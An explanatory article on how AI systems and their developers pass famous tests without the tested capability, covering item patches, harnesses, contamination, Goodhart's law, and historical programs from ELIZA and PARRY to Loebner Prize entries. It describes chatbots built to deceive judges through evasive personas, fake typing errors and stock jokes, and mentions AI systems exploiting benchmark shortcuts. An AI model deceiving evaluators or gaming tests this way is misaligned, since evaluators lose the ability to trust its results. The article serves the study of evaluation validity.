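# When AI Developers Optimize for What Skeptics Test Instead of the Capability in Question

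## How a system can pass a test without having the capability

People who doubt that a machine is intelligent often try to settle the matter with a question, a puzzle or a conversation, and they take the result as evidence about far more than that one exchange. Critics publish these tests and the public repeats them, so developers of artificial intelligence (AI) get to know them and can work on passing them. Since the 1950s, this has led to repeated disputes over whether a system that begins to pass a test it used to fail has become more capable or has been prepared for the test.

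A case from April 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a system has a capability or has only been fixed to pass the test. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had long miscounted the r's in "strawberry", and the question had become famous. On April 28 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now got it right. Users promptly tried "cranberry", which also has three r's. According to 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’*, the chatbot repeatedly found only one. The reporter for TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass...* (2026) got the answer two. Both outlets suspected that OpenAI had written a fix for the one word. Neither had evidence from inside OpenAI, and a few wrong answers are weak evidence, because a model that usually counts letters correctly would still sometimes get "strawberry" right and "cranberry" wrong.

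A system's capability is what it can do across the range of tasks that a test is meant to sample, including tasks nobody has tried on it. A test item is one task from that range. For example, counting the r's in "strawberry" is an item, and the capability might be counting any letter in any word. Many people who shared the question had something broader in mind, such as whether the machine understands anything, and a single item is weaker evidence for a broader claim.

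Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score reflects the quality that a test is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. The benchmark GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, using grade-school word problems and counting an answer as right if it matches the stored solution exactly. A benchmark's questions are a sample of all those it could have included, and if the sample is poor, the score is a poor guide to the capability. If the questions come from an exam that forbids calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with, and a good score will not predict how a model copes with awkward ones. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of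 construct validity. A famous trick question is a worse measure than any of them, since it is a single question that people picked because machines got it wrong.

With people, though, a few well-chosen questions are often enough to show whether someone understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal account of why. Someone who believes that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, rather than five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one attempt exposes the mistake. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that sorts all relevant examples into valid and invalid. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that any interpretation people actually hold, if it matches the correct one on those questions, matches it on every example. This guarantee covers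 only human interpretations. A language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which learns from vast amounts of text) may have an interpretation that no human holds, one that is correct on every keystone question and wrong elsewhere.

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases in seven models from 2024 and early 2025, using 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to alter one. They made mistakes a little over a quarter of the time when sorting true examples from false ones, compared with half for guessing. The study assumes that a person who can define a concept can also use it, which some teachers would dispute, and newer models may do better. Whatever the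 exact figures, an exam that measures understanding in people can measure it in machines only if machines make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

### Four routes to a pass

Suppose a system failed a known item last month and passes it today. It may have improved in general and now do better on many items, including this one. The developer may have used domain training, which means training on many tasks that resemble the test. The developer may have added an item patch, a change that fixes only the one known question, such as a hand-written rule or a few training examples that contain the answer. Or the model may be the same and only the harness has changed. The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its instructions, memory and tools. A harness for letter counting could pass the word to a three-line program that counts the letters.

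The obvious way to tell whether a system has a capability or can only pass the test is to ask it a different question. *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020), a paper on method in language research, argues that a model that does well on one dataset has shown only that it can handle that dataset. Before concluding that the model has mastered the task, researchers would want to see it succeed on new examples of the task, perhaps in a different form. A sibling test applies this reasoning to a famous question by asking a new one of the same kind and difficulty, such as how many r's are in "cranberry" instead of "strawberry".

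| Route to the pass | Sibling tests | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Success carries over | Many improve too |
| Domain training | Success carries over to tasks close to the training material | Little or no change |
| Item patch | Failures continue at the old rate | No change |
| Harness | Success where the added tool or strategy fits | No change, unless the harness is general |

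Sibling tests are good at exposing item patches but poor at separating domain training from general improvement, since both predict success. Confusing the two can distort the record of progress in the whole field. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the phrase "training on the test task" for practices in which developers use what they know about a test when they train a model. They do not regard this as malpractice, since it involves no leaked questions. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, newer models appeared to get more out of a given amount of computing than older ones. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all the models the same practice before the test, old and new models followed the same curve. However, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*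 (2026) points out that on reasoning tasks the comparison can depend on which practice material one picks.

Whether domain training confers the capability depends on what the test was meant to measure. Thousands of letter-counting exercises are a good way to teach a chatbot to count letters, and that is enough for a user who needs letters counted. But if the critic was using letter counting to test for care or understanding in general, the score after such training is no longer evidence of either.

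Harnesses raise a different problem, because a score may reflect the ability of the people who built the harness rather than the model's. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that publishes puzzles easy for people and hard for machines, reports an example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its collection of small games without instructions. The Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the games and then tried the results on a wider set. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness. On another game it scored 0.0% either way. The model could evidently perceive and play the first game once it was given a strategy, but that strategy did not help in the second. The Foundation still expects some harness research to matter in the long run. Harness techniques can lead to general improvements in models, as when OpenAI enabled its o1 model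 to reason in steps, which earlier models had to be prompted to do.

A model can learn the answer to a famous question without anyone at the company intending it, because the question and answer appear on many web pages and web pages are training material. Researchers use the term "contamination" when training data contains test questions or close copies of them. *BaitBench* (2026), a study of how AI systems exploit shortcuts, notes that test material can also enter through other datasets derived from a benchmark, and that paraphrased questions escape a filter that looks for identical wording. Developers who want to rule out contamination have to search for it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared wording, near-duplicates and similar meaning. From outside, an accidental leak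 of one question looks the same as a deliberate patch, because in both cases the system handles the known question but does poorly on similar ones.

### Turing's game and Block's machine

One possible defence is a test with no fixed items, such as the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man by asking them typed questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He offered this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?" In most later versions, a judge just has to tell a machine from a person.

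The interrogator in Turing's imitation game may bring up almost any subject, from sonnets to chess, so the game is much harder to prepare for than a list of questions. But a machine still succeeds by seeming human. Turing assumed that its best strategy would be to give the answers a man would naturally give. In one of his sample exchanges, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

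In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that open questioning could not defeat preparation, even in principle. An hour-long test allows an immense but finite number of conversations, because English has a finite number of words and a typist can type only so many sentences in an hour. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing every one of these conversations in which one party's side is sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that start with that sentence, picks one at random and types its next line. When the judge replies, it looks for conversations that start with those three lines, and so on until the hour ends. The machine has a sensible answer to anything, but Block said it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers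 thought of every remark beforehand.

Block does not think the same is true of every program just because programmers wrote it. If engineers gave a machine general means of learning and solving problems, its solutions would be its own. He compares a machine without such means to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. The man's brilliant play is not evidence of his own ability at chess.

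The standard objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself calculates that, with 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour-long conversation, the list would contain 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever one is asked, and that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Others have disputed what the example proves. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but locates the fault in its linguistic behaviour rather than, as Block does, in its internal process.

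The size of the list matters a good deal in testing real systems. No developer can store every conversation, so one who relies on stored answers has to guess which questions will come. A sibling test works by asking questions the developer didn't anticipate. A Block machine is easy to make when the test items are few and public. The ARC Prize Foundation released one for its own games, a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. Block also saw that a conversation machine might need only a fairly small stock of stored exchanges, plus a bag of tricks for everything else, if it had to do only as well as most people.

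### Goodhart's law and Chollet's criterion

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A measure is useful as long as it rises and falls with the thing one cares about. Once people work to raise the measure, they will find ways to do so without improving the thing itself, and these are often the easiest ways. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that under strong enough pressure the two can even move in opposite directions, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. In *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin describe a milder form in AI testing, where a benchmark's scores come to reflect familiarity with the benchmark as it gains influence, a problem known in schools as teaching to the test.

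The law is a tendency, and some tests remain useful even after developers target them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes how researchers built new test sets for image-recognition benchmarks that the field had targeted for years. Every model did worse on the new images, but the models that led on the old tests also led on the new ones. The old scores were too high but still ranked the models correctly. Those tests contained thousands of images, so developers had little to gain from fixing a model's answers one at a time. When the test is a single famous question, fixing one answer is enough to pass.

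François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the first ARC puzzles, distinguishes skill from intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Skill is how well a system does a task, and intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what it started with and what it has experienced. People use general abilities to learn chess, so playing it well is reasonable evidence that a person has those abilities. A developer can give a machine the same skill by building knowledge of the game into the program or by supplying enormous amounts of practice, and then the skill is little evidence of any other ability.

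On Chollet's account, a test of intelligence therefore has to use tasks that are new to both the system and its developer. A task may be new to the system because it never came up in training, even though the developer knew of it and wrote the program to handle it. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for success on tasks that neither the system nor its developer has prepared for, and he counts only this kind of success as evidence of intelligence. This criterion excludes item patches and purpose-built harnesses. It also shows the limits of a private test set. Developers cannot see the questions, but if they know what type to expect, they can still train the system on that domain.

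*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions the definition behind the criterion. It grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. The criterion is also hard to apply, because outsiders rarely know what a developer prepared for. On its official leaderboard for *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, and it aims to report only systems that were not specially prepared for the games. It acknowledges that a model may still be using its own tools on the company's servers, which the Foundation cannot inspect.

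## Early demonstrations: machine translation, ELIZA, SHRDLU and PARRY

The language programs of the 1950s to the 1970s are easier to judge than current chatbots because their makers published much of how the programs worked. A reader can often tell which other inputs a program would have handled correctly.

### Sixty sentences of Russian

On January 7, 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and a computer printed them in English. IBM had developed the system with linguists at Georgetown University. The story made the front page of the New York Times, and Hutchins writes in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the demonstration probably brought machine translation the most widespread publicity it has ever received.

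The system had a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately, and six rules. Its dictionary gave each Russian item one or two English equivalents and some numerical codes. The rules used the codes on neighbouring items to choose between equivalents and to put the English words in order. For example, the Russian stem "ugl-" can mean coal or angle, and the ending "-a" indicates angle. The stem's code made the program check the ending, and the code on "-a" selected the second meaning, so "ugla" came out as "angle".

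Other codes worked only because the designers knew which sentences the program would translate. The verb "yavlyayetsya" can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them by checking a code on the word before the verb. The designers gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears", which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning." They gave "compounds" the code for "constitutes", which produced "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry", although the subject of that sentence is "science". Russian also uses this verb to say that someone is a director, but given a sentence saying that Vladimir is a director, the program would still have chosen "appears".

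Leon Dostert, who led the project at Georgetown, and the linguist Paul Garvin also chose sentences that avoided difficulties. None were questions or negatives, and few of the translations needed "the" or "a", which Russian lacks. Most of the sixty or so sentences were short statements about chemistry in a handful of patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes." Hutchins concludes that the program could have translated many more chemistry sentences of the same patterns with a larger dictionary. He sees no such potential in the dozen or so sentences on general topics, because the designers had written the entries and codes specifically for them. Newspapers preferred to quote the general sentences, which their readers could appreciate more easily, so the public judged the system largely by the sentences that gave the least evidence of what else it could translate.

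The press did report the 250 words and six rules, along with Dostert's forecast that machine translation might be achieved in important areas of several languages in "five, perhaps three, years" and his estimate that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The Central Intelligence Agency then paid for a full project at Georgetown, with about $400,000 over the first three years and nearly $1.5 million later. The new team studied the 1954 codes for a few months and abandoned them. A Soviet group that demonstrated a system in 1956 also started small, with 952 English words, but its dictionary included parts of speech and other grammatical information, which made the system easy to extend to new subjects.

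Hutchins does not think the 1954 demonstration was a fraud, since the program ran and its rules produced the translations. He finds one clear case of deception in 1961, when Ariadne Lukjanow, a former member of the Georgetown project, presented a system at a conference in Teddington, England. The system produced excellent translations of articles from the newspaper Pravda, but her group refused every request to try it on another Russian text.

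The 1954 sentences did more damage as a standard for later systems. By 1966 the US government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related work, and a committee known as ALPAC (1966) reported on the results. It printed recent machine translations of an article on space biology, in which guinea pigs appear as "maritime piglets" and many words are still in Russian. It also printed eleven sentences from the Georgetown-IBM system and remarked that these older samples were more readable. Hutchins criticizes the committee for ignoring how narrow the first system was, which is a little unfair, because ALPAC described the old sentences as "simple, or selected, text" and called such results "deceptively encouraging". Still, the comparison made ten years of work look like a decline, even though the later systems were attempting a much harder task.

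ALPAC had better evidence for its negative verdict on machine translation. When it had people correct machine translations, correcting them took as long as translating from scratch. The Air Force was paying $36 per 1,000 Russian words for machine translation with human correction, while contractors charged $33 for human translation. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years.

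### ELIZA's way of not needing to know

Dostert's group got good results by choosing the input. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), let people type whatever they liked, but gave his program a role in which hardly any reply would seem wrong. The program, described in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966), follows a replaceable script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their own statements back to them.

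In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA produces its reply in five steps:

1. It scans the sentence from left to right for keywords listed in the script. It finds none before the comma, so it discards "Well".
2. It swaps pronouns. "My" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you", which gives "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. It picks the keyword with the highest rank, in this case "my". The word "computer" has a very high rank, so a sentence that contains it will usually get a reply like "Do computers worry you?", whatever else the user wrote.
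4. It applies a decomposition rule, a template that cuts the sentence into parts. The template here is any words, then "your", then any words, and the last part is "boyfriend made you come here".
5. It applies a reassembly rule, which builds a reply from the parts. This one puts "your" in front of the last part, and ELIZA prints "Your boyfriend made you come here." Most templates have several reassembly rules, and the program takes them in turn to avoid repeating itself.

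If a sentence has no keyword, ELIZA prints a neutral remark such as "Please go on" or returns to something it stored earlier. Near the end of the published conversation, the user describes her father as afraid of everybody, then types "Bullies". ELIZA prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The program used a stored sentence because "bullies" was not in its script, but the question looks like a therapist's insight.

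Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. A travel agent who gave the same reply would seem incompetent. Programmers who later entered chatbots in contests looked for other roles that would excuse ignorance.

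Weizenbaum wanted his explanation to make readers think less of the program, and wrote that "few programs ever needed it more". The explanation did not have that effect on everyone. The University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a lecture summary of his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, lists three reactions that shocked him. People wanted to talk to ELIZA in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed the program had solved the problem of understanding natural language. One of the therapists was the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who wrote with two colleagues in 1966 that a computer system might handle several hundred patients an hour.

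In a follow-up paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) argues that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose, and that neither people nor machines ever understand absolutely. By that standard, a defender of ELIZA could say that it understood enough for its purpose, which was to keep someone talking. People who thought it had solved language understanding were drawing a conclusion about conversations with other purposes, which would have required the program to have some knowledge.

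### SHRDLU and its one famous dialogue

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. The program controlled a simulated robot arm above a simulated table of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and it kept a record of where everything was and what the arm had done. Sarah Lawrence College's *SHRDLU the Robot* reproduces part of a dialogue in which Winograd tells the program to find a block "taller than the one you are holding" and put it into the box. SHRDLU identifies the block he means. It later explains why it moved one object by naming the step that the move made possible, then the reason for that step, and so on back to his request. Winograd also defines "steeple", a word missing from the program's vocabulary, as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, and SHRDLU builds one.

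SHRDLU's answers depended on the state of the table, so if someone had moved the red cube and asked the same question again, the program would have changed its answer correctly. ELIZA could not have done this, since its replies depended only on the user's words and a few stored phrases. SHRDLU's behavior is good evidence of understanding, but only within a world that can be described in about fifty words.

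Many readers concluded that computers would soon understand ordinary English. The essay *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* argues that this was a more reasonable mistake than it now seems. A person who can follow instructions about "the one you are holding" can also follow a conversation about the weather, and nobody had yet seen a machine that could do only the first. The optimism faded as researchers tried to build programs for settings where words are more ambiguous and programmers cannot list every relevant fact beforehand.

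The published dialogue also made SHRDLU look better at handling its own blocks than it was. In a 1991 interview with the Charles Babbage Institute (*Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*), Winograd recalled that he had "very carefully worked through, line by line" the dialogue. He said the program would probably answer a new question that was close in form and content to one of those, but he had not tried to get it to the point where someone else could sit down and use it to move blocks around. "Pressure was for something you could demo," he said, and he thought that AI had suffered a lot from this. He compared the results to Potemkin villages, the fake settlements supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

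Winograd's account suggests that SHRDLU's performance reflected both general ability and preparation. Its methods for analysing sentences and planning actions could succeed on sentences he had never tried, but he also worked on one set of sentences until all of them succeeded. Readers could not tell how often the program would fail on others, because he published only the conversation that worked.

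### PARRY, the psychiatrists and a typewriter

Colby, the psychiatrist who had seen a future for automated therapy, later wrote PARRY, a program that played a patient. He believed that a person in a paranoid state searches what others say for signs of hostility, and he wanted to find out whether a program built on this idea would talk like a paranoid patient. PARRY compared each typed sentence with patterns that Colby's group at Stanford had labelled malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a number for anger, a threat raised one for fear, and a third number, for mistrust, rose with both. PARRY then chose a prewritten reply from a list that suited the topic and the three numbers.

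Dozens of psychiatrists and psychologists tried early versions of PARRY, and Colby's group used these conversations to improve the program. *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971) reports that three of the clinicians diagnosed brain damage. The group attributed this to PARRY's irrelevant answers, which resulted from its poor grasp of English. For the formal test, psychiatrists interviewed patients and PARRY by teletype, a typewriter connected to a computer, and rated how paranoid each one was. An assistant corrected the psychiatrists' spelling before their messages reached the program. The psychiatrists did not know that a program was involved. The group had learned that judges who knew this asked questions meant to expose the program and neglected questions about paranoia.

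PARRY and the patients received similar ratings, but this did not show whether an expert who knew about the program could identify it. In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients...*, Colby and Hilf (1972) had eight psychiatrists each interview a patient and PARRY, again without telling them about the program. They then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, explained that one interview in each pair was with a computer, and asked which one. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right. Computer scientists might be better at recognizing a program, so Colby and Hilf sent the same transcripts to 100 members of a computing society. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right.

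Both groups did about as well as chance. With only 41 replies, though, the true success rate among psychiatrists could have been anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so some ability to spot the program may have gone undetected. The design matters more than the sample size, because the judges could only read the transcripts and the interviewers had no reason to ask anything that a patient would not expect. In the published transcript, the interviewer asks PARRY how it likes the hospital and it replies, "I don't communicate very much with others." Most people who gave this answer would seem not to have followed the question, but a paranoid patient would seem guarded. The patient's role therefore made PARRY's failures easy to excuse, much as the therapist's role did for ELIZA. Colby and Hilf acknowledged that in an ideal test the judges would conduct the interviews themselves, and that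 PARRY would fail it.

Weizenbaum responded with a joke in a 1974 letter to *Communications of the ACM*, describing a model of infantile autism that needed only an electric typewriter. The interviewer types a question and the typewriter does not respond. Autistic patients were then commonly thought not to respond either, so an expert could not tell the two transcripts apart. Weizenbaum's point was that indistinguishable transcripts are no evidence that a machine works like a patient, especially if the patient's condition allows unhelpful answers.

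Colby's group had already addressed part of this objection in its 1971 paper, which treats successful imitation and correct explanation as separate questions. The group had also built a weak and a strong version of PARRY and checked whether psychiatrists' ratings of severity matched the settings. A silent typewriter has no milder setting, so it could pass only the transcript test, which was the test whose result sounded like a win in Turing's game.

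### Dennett's quick probe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett retells Weizenbaum's joke with approval in *Can Machines Think?* (1985), although the essay defends Turing. Dennett says Turing assumed that nothing could win the imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. He calls this the quick-probe assumption, because a short test stands in for many others that nobody has time to run.

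Dennett illustrates the idea with a test for great cities. A city counts as great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. This is a good quick test because a city with all four almost certainly has theatres, libraries and much else that the test leaves out. But if the people of Great Falls, Montana, wanted their town to pass, they could hire some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt. The town would then pass without being a great city, so the test is informative only as long as nobody provides the four items just to pass it.

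Dennett thought PARRY had benefited from being prepared for its judges' questions. Colby later ran a stricter trial in which psychiatrists interviewed both the program and a patient, knowing that one of the two was a computer, and still did little better than chance. Dennett attributed this to the psychiatrists keeping to their usual questions, for which Colby's team had carefully prepared PARRY. He thought they did so partly from habit and partly because it would have been unethical to toy with someone who might be ill. One judge instead asked about the saying "Don't cry over spilled milk." PARRY replied that maybe it meant one had to watch out for the Mafia, a stock answer that was believable only from a paranoid patient.

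Dennett's remedy is to let the judges ask anything and to make sure they use that freedom. He borrows a pair of sentences from Winograd to show how demanding a simple question can be. In one, a committee denies a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence", and in the other, "because they feared violence". Readers know at once that "they" means the group in the first sentence and the committee in the second. Since the grammar allows either reading, they must rely on what they know about committees, parades and politics. A judge can make up any number of such questions on any subject, and Dennett did not believe that a programmer could prepare for them all without giving the machine real knowledge of the world. He therefore held that a computer that passed an unrestricted test would be a thinker in every theoretically interesting sense.

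Dennett's argument is about what people can build, so Block's imaginary machine, which stores every sensible conversation, does not refute it. But the argument depends on the empirical claim that there is no easier way to make a machine converse well on any subject than to give it the other abilities that go with good conversation in people. If engineers found an easier way, even a determined judge who was free to ask anything could be wrong about what else the machine could do.

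## The Loebner Prize: programs written for the judges

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test, plus a small prize each year for the most human-like entry. The psychologist Robert Epstein directed the contest for the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a research centre in Massachusetts. Dennett headed the contest's committee, which also included Weizenbaum, six years after arguing that judges must be free to ask anything. The committee knew that no existing program could survive open questioning, so to give the programs a chance, it wrote rules that limited what judges could ask.

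One of the referees, the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber, describes these rules in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Each terminal had a single topic, and the judges had to keep to it. The rules also banned "trickery or guile" and required judges to talk as they would to another person. The committee and the referees spent some time trying to work out what this meant. One suggestion was to allow anything a judge might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. A judge whose topic was Washington, DC, could then ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket.

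### Boston, November 1991

The contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on November 8, 1991. The committee recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, choosing people with no special knowledge of computing. According to *Discover* (1992), the reasoning was that such people would not recognize when a program was parroting them or evading a question. Six terminals ran programs, whose topics included burgundy wines, dry martinis and problems in relationships. At the other two, people discussed Shakespeare and women's clothing. The committee had planned for four humans and about fifteen minutes per conversation, but faulty rented computers and reporters' deadlines reduced this to two humans and about seven minutes. Each judge ranked the terminals from least to most human-like, then drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people.

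The two humans had the best average rankings. The program in third place, by computer consultant Joseph Weintraub, won the $1,500 prize, and five of the ten judges classified it as human. Two judges also classified a program by Colby, who wrote PARRY, as human, and one did the same for a program simulating a seven-year-old. In total, judges mistook programs for humans in eight of sixty verdicts, which is less impressive than the San Jose Mercury News headline, "Computer fools half of human panel."

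Some judges also mistook Cynthia Clay, a human who discussed Shakespeare, for a machine. Shieber counts three such judges, while Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, and Epstein count only two. At least one judge made the mistake because they thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

The scoring may have caused one or two of the errors. The judges knew that people were operating at least two of the terminals. There were exactly two people, so a judge who counted Clay as a machine had to count at least one program as a person to reach two. Epstein replied that this could have forced a mistake in only two cases, and that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a human had ranked it above at least one of the real people.

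The judges were also easy to fool, as the organizers had reason to know from interviewing applicants for the job. They had the applicants type to ELIZA on a laptop with no wires connecting it to anything, and Seibel reports that more than half said they had been talking to a person. The experts who watched the contest said they could tell the programs from the people almost at once.

### Whimsical conversation

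Weintraub's program, PC Therapist, stored thousands of quotations and used some rules, much like ELIZA's, to turn a judge's words into a question. When one judge asked if it could give a direct answer just once, it replied, "You like to think I once just answer you, don't you?"

A reply like this would have been a plain failure from a program that was supposed to discuss burgundy. But Weintraub had declared his topic to be "whimsical conversation", which is more a style of talking than a topic. A whimsical speaker is expected to ignore questions and change the subject, so a judge could not tell whether the program had misunderstood or was being whimsical as promised. When a stored joke happened to fit, the judge could credit the program with wit. Shieber called this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after the program whose irrelevant answers had passed for paranoia. He thought Weintraub had elegantly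 exploited a loophole in the rules and deserved to win.

At the press conference after the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. The referees had discussed that technique the night before, and it counted as trickery. His next suggestion, to ask the same question several times, was also against the rules. Five judges identified the program from ordinary conversation, but the contest prohibited the questions that would have exposed it quickly.

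Judges saw each message appear letter by letter, so programmers imitated human typing as well as conversation. PC Therapist would hit a wrong key and go back to correct it. Another program did the same but then typed the correction ten times faster than any human could. A machine can make random typing errors without understanding anything. The wrong sum in Turing's sample exchange would be harder to fake, because a machine has to recognize a sum before it can give a believable wrong answer.

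### The night cleaner

From 1995 the judges could talk about anything and use any trick they liked. This was a problem for Thomas Whalen, who had won in 1994 with TIPS, a system that matched questions on a single topic to prepared answers. He could not prepare answers on every topic, so he wrote a character who would have little to say about most of them. The character was a university cleaner who knew nothing from books or newspapers because he could barely read, and who missed prime-time television because he worked nights. He was also about to lose his job over a stolen radio. Whalen had written answers about the radio, so he hoped the judges would ask about it.

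Jason Hutchens, an Australian programmer who entered the following year, reproduces one of the conversations in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1996). The cleaner mentions feeling sick in the stomach, and the judge asks whether he is taking Pepto, a stomach medicine. The cleaner replies that he never stole anything in his life, presumably because the program had matched "taking" to its story about theft. When the judge asks where he works, he names a building, but when the judge objects to his language, he says only "Huh?" and "Beats me."

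The cleaner character gave the program an excuse for not knowing things, but this helped little when it failed to understand a simple remark. A younger character might have excused both. Eugene Goostman, a simulated boy, later became much more famous than the cleaner.

Weintraub won again in 1995. Whalen thought he had lost because he refused to use irrelevant remarks, which judges tolerated better than "I don't know". The judges agreed that his cleaner character had the most distinct personality of any program, but they did not treat this as a sign of intelligence.

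According to Hutchens, the programs did considerably worse in 1995 than in earlier years. He attributes this partly to the judges' new freedom and partly to the judges themselves, who all worked in the computer industry, mostly as journalists. Since the organizers changed the rules and the judges at the same time, the result cannot show how much the freedom mattered.

### One month's work

Hutchens entered the 1996 contest to prove that it was badly designed. Weintraub had spent five years on PC Therapist, but Hutchens allowed himself only February, reasoning that if he could win with a month's work, something was wrong with the contest.

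He started by reading the transcripts of all the previous contests. He found that the biggest giveaway was programs repeating themselves word for word. Long replies seemed more human than short ones. Judges nearly always ended a question with a question mark and usually began it with a word like "what" or "where", so a program could easily detect and rearrange it. He took the idea of giving the program emotions from a magazine article by a human participant in the 1994 contest, who believed that his rudeness had made him convincing. He based the program's personality on his own so that the replies he wrote would be consistent.

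The program, HeX, dealt with a judge's message one sentence at a time, and tried these methods in order until one of them produced a reply:

1. It looked for keywords and printed a stored reply that it had not used before.
2. It checked whether the sentence was a trick, such as a mathematical question or a string of nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
3. It had another program, MegaHAL, generate a sentence, and used it if it passed certain checks, such as containing two or more keywords.
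4. It fitted the judge's own words into one of hundreds of templates, so that "What is a glooble?" might produce "I don't know what a glooble is".
5. It complained about the judge's grammar or something of the kind.
6. It printed whatever MegaHAL came up with.

HeX also had jokes for judges who typed nothing, and it sometimes raised a new subject for which Hutchens had already written replies.

MegaHAL was an older program by Hutchens, who entered it separately for fun and expected it to come last. It recorded which words followed each pair of words in its training text. If "the cat" was sometimes followed by "sat", it could write "the cat sat", then look up what followed "cat sat", and so on. It favoured sentences that contained the judge's keywords. Hutchens trained it partly on transcripts of earlier Loebner contests, so some of its phrases came from the same kind of conversation it would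 be judged on.

Unlike an item patch, the joke module covered a whole class of questions, but it did not help HeX answer any of them. A judge who tried a sibling test by asking a new sum would have got another joke, as they might have from a person who found the question silly. To expose the program, the judge would have had to insist on an answer or keep asking until the jokes ran out.

HeX won the 1996 prize, and a University of St Andrews lecture slide, *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, also names Hutchens as the winning programmer. The contest had only five judges, five programs and one human, according to *Salon*'s *Machine Language* (1997), which was written by the human contestant. The month he spent on HeX slightly understates the work, because Hutchens had already finished MegaHAL, its most complicated module. Still, he beat programs that had taken years to write, largely by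 studying what judges typed. He called his entries "glorious hacks" and did not think they had brought anyone closer to a machine that understands language.

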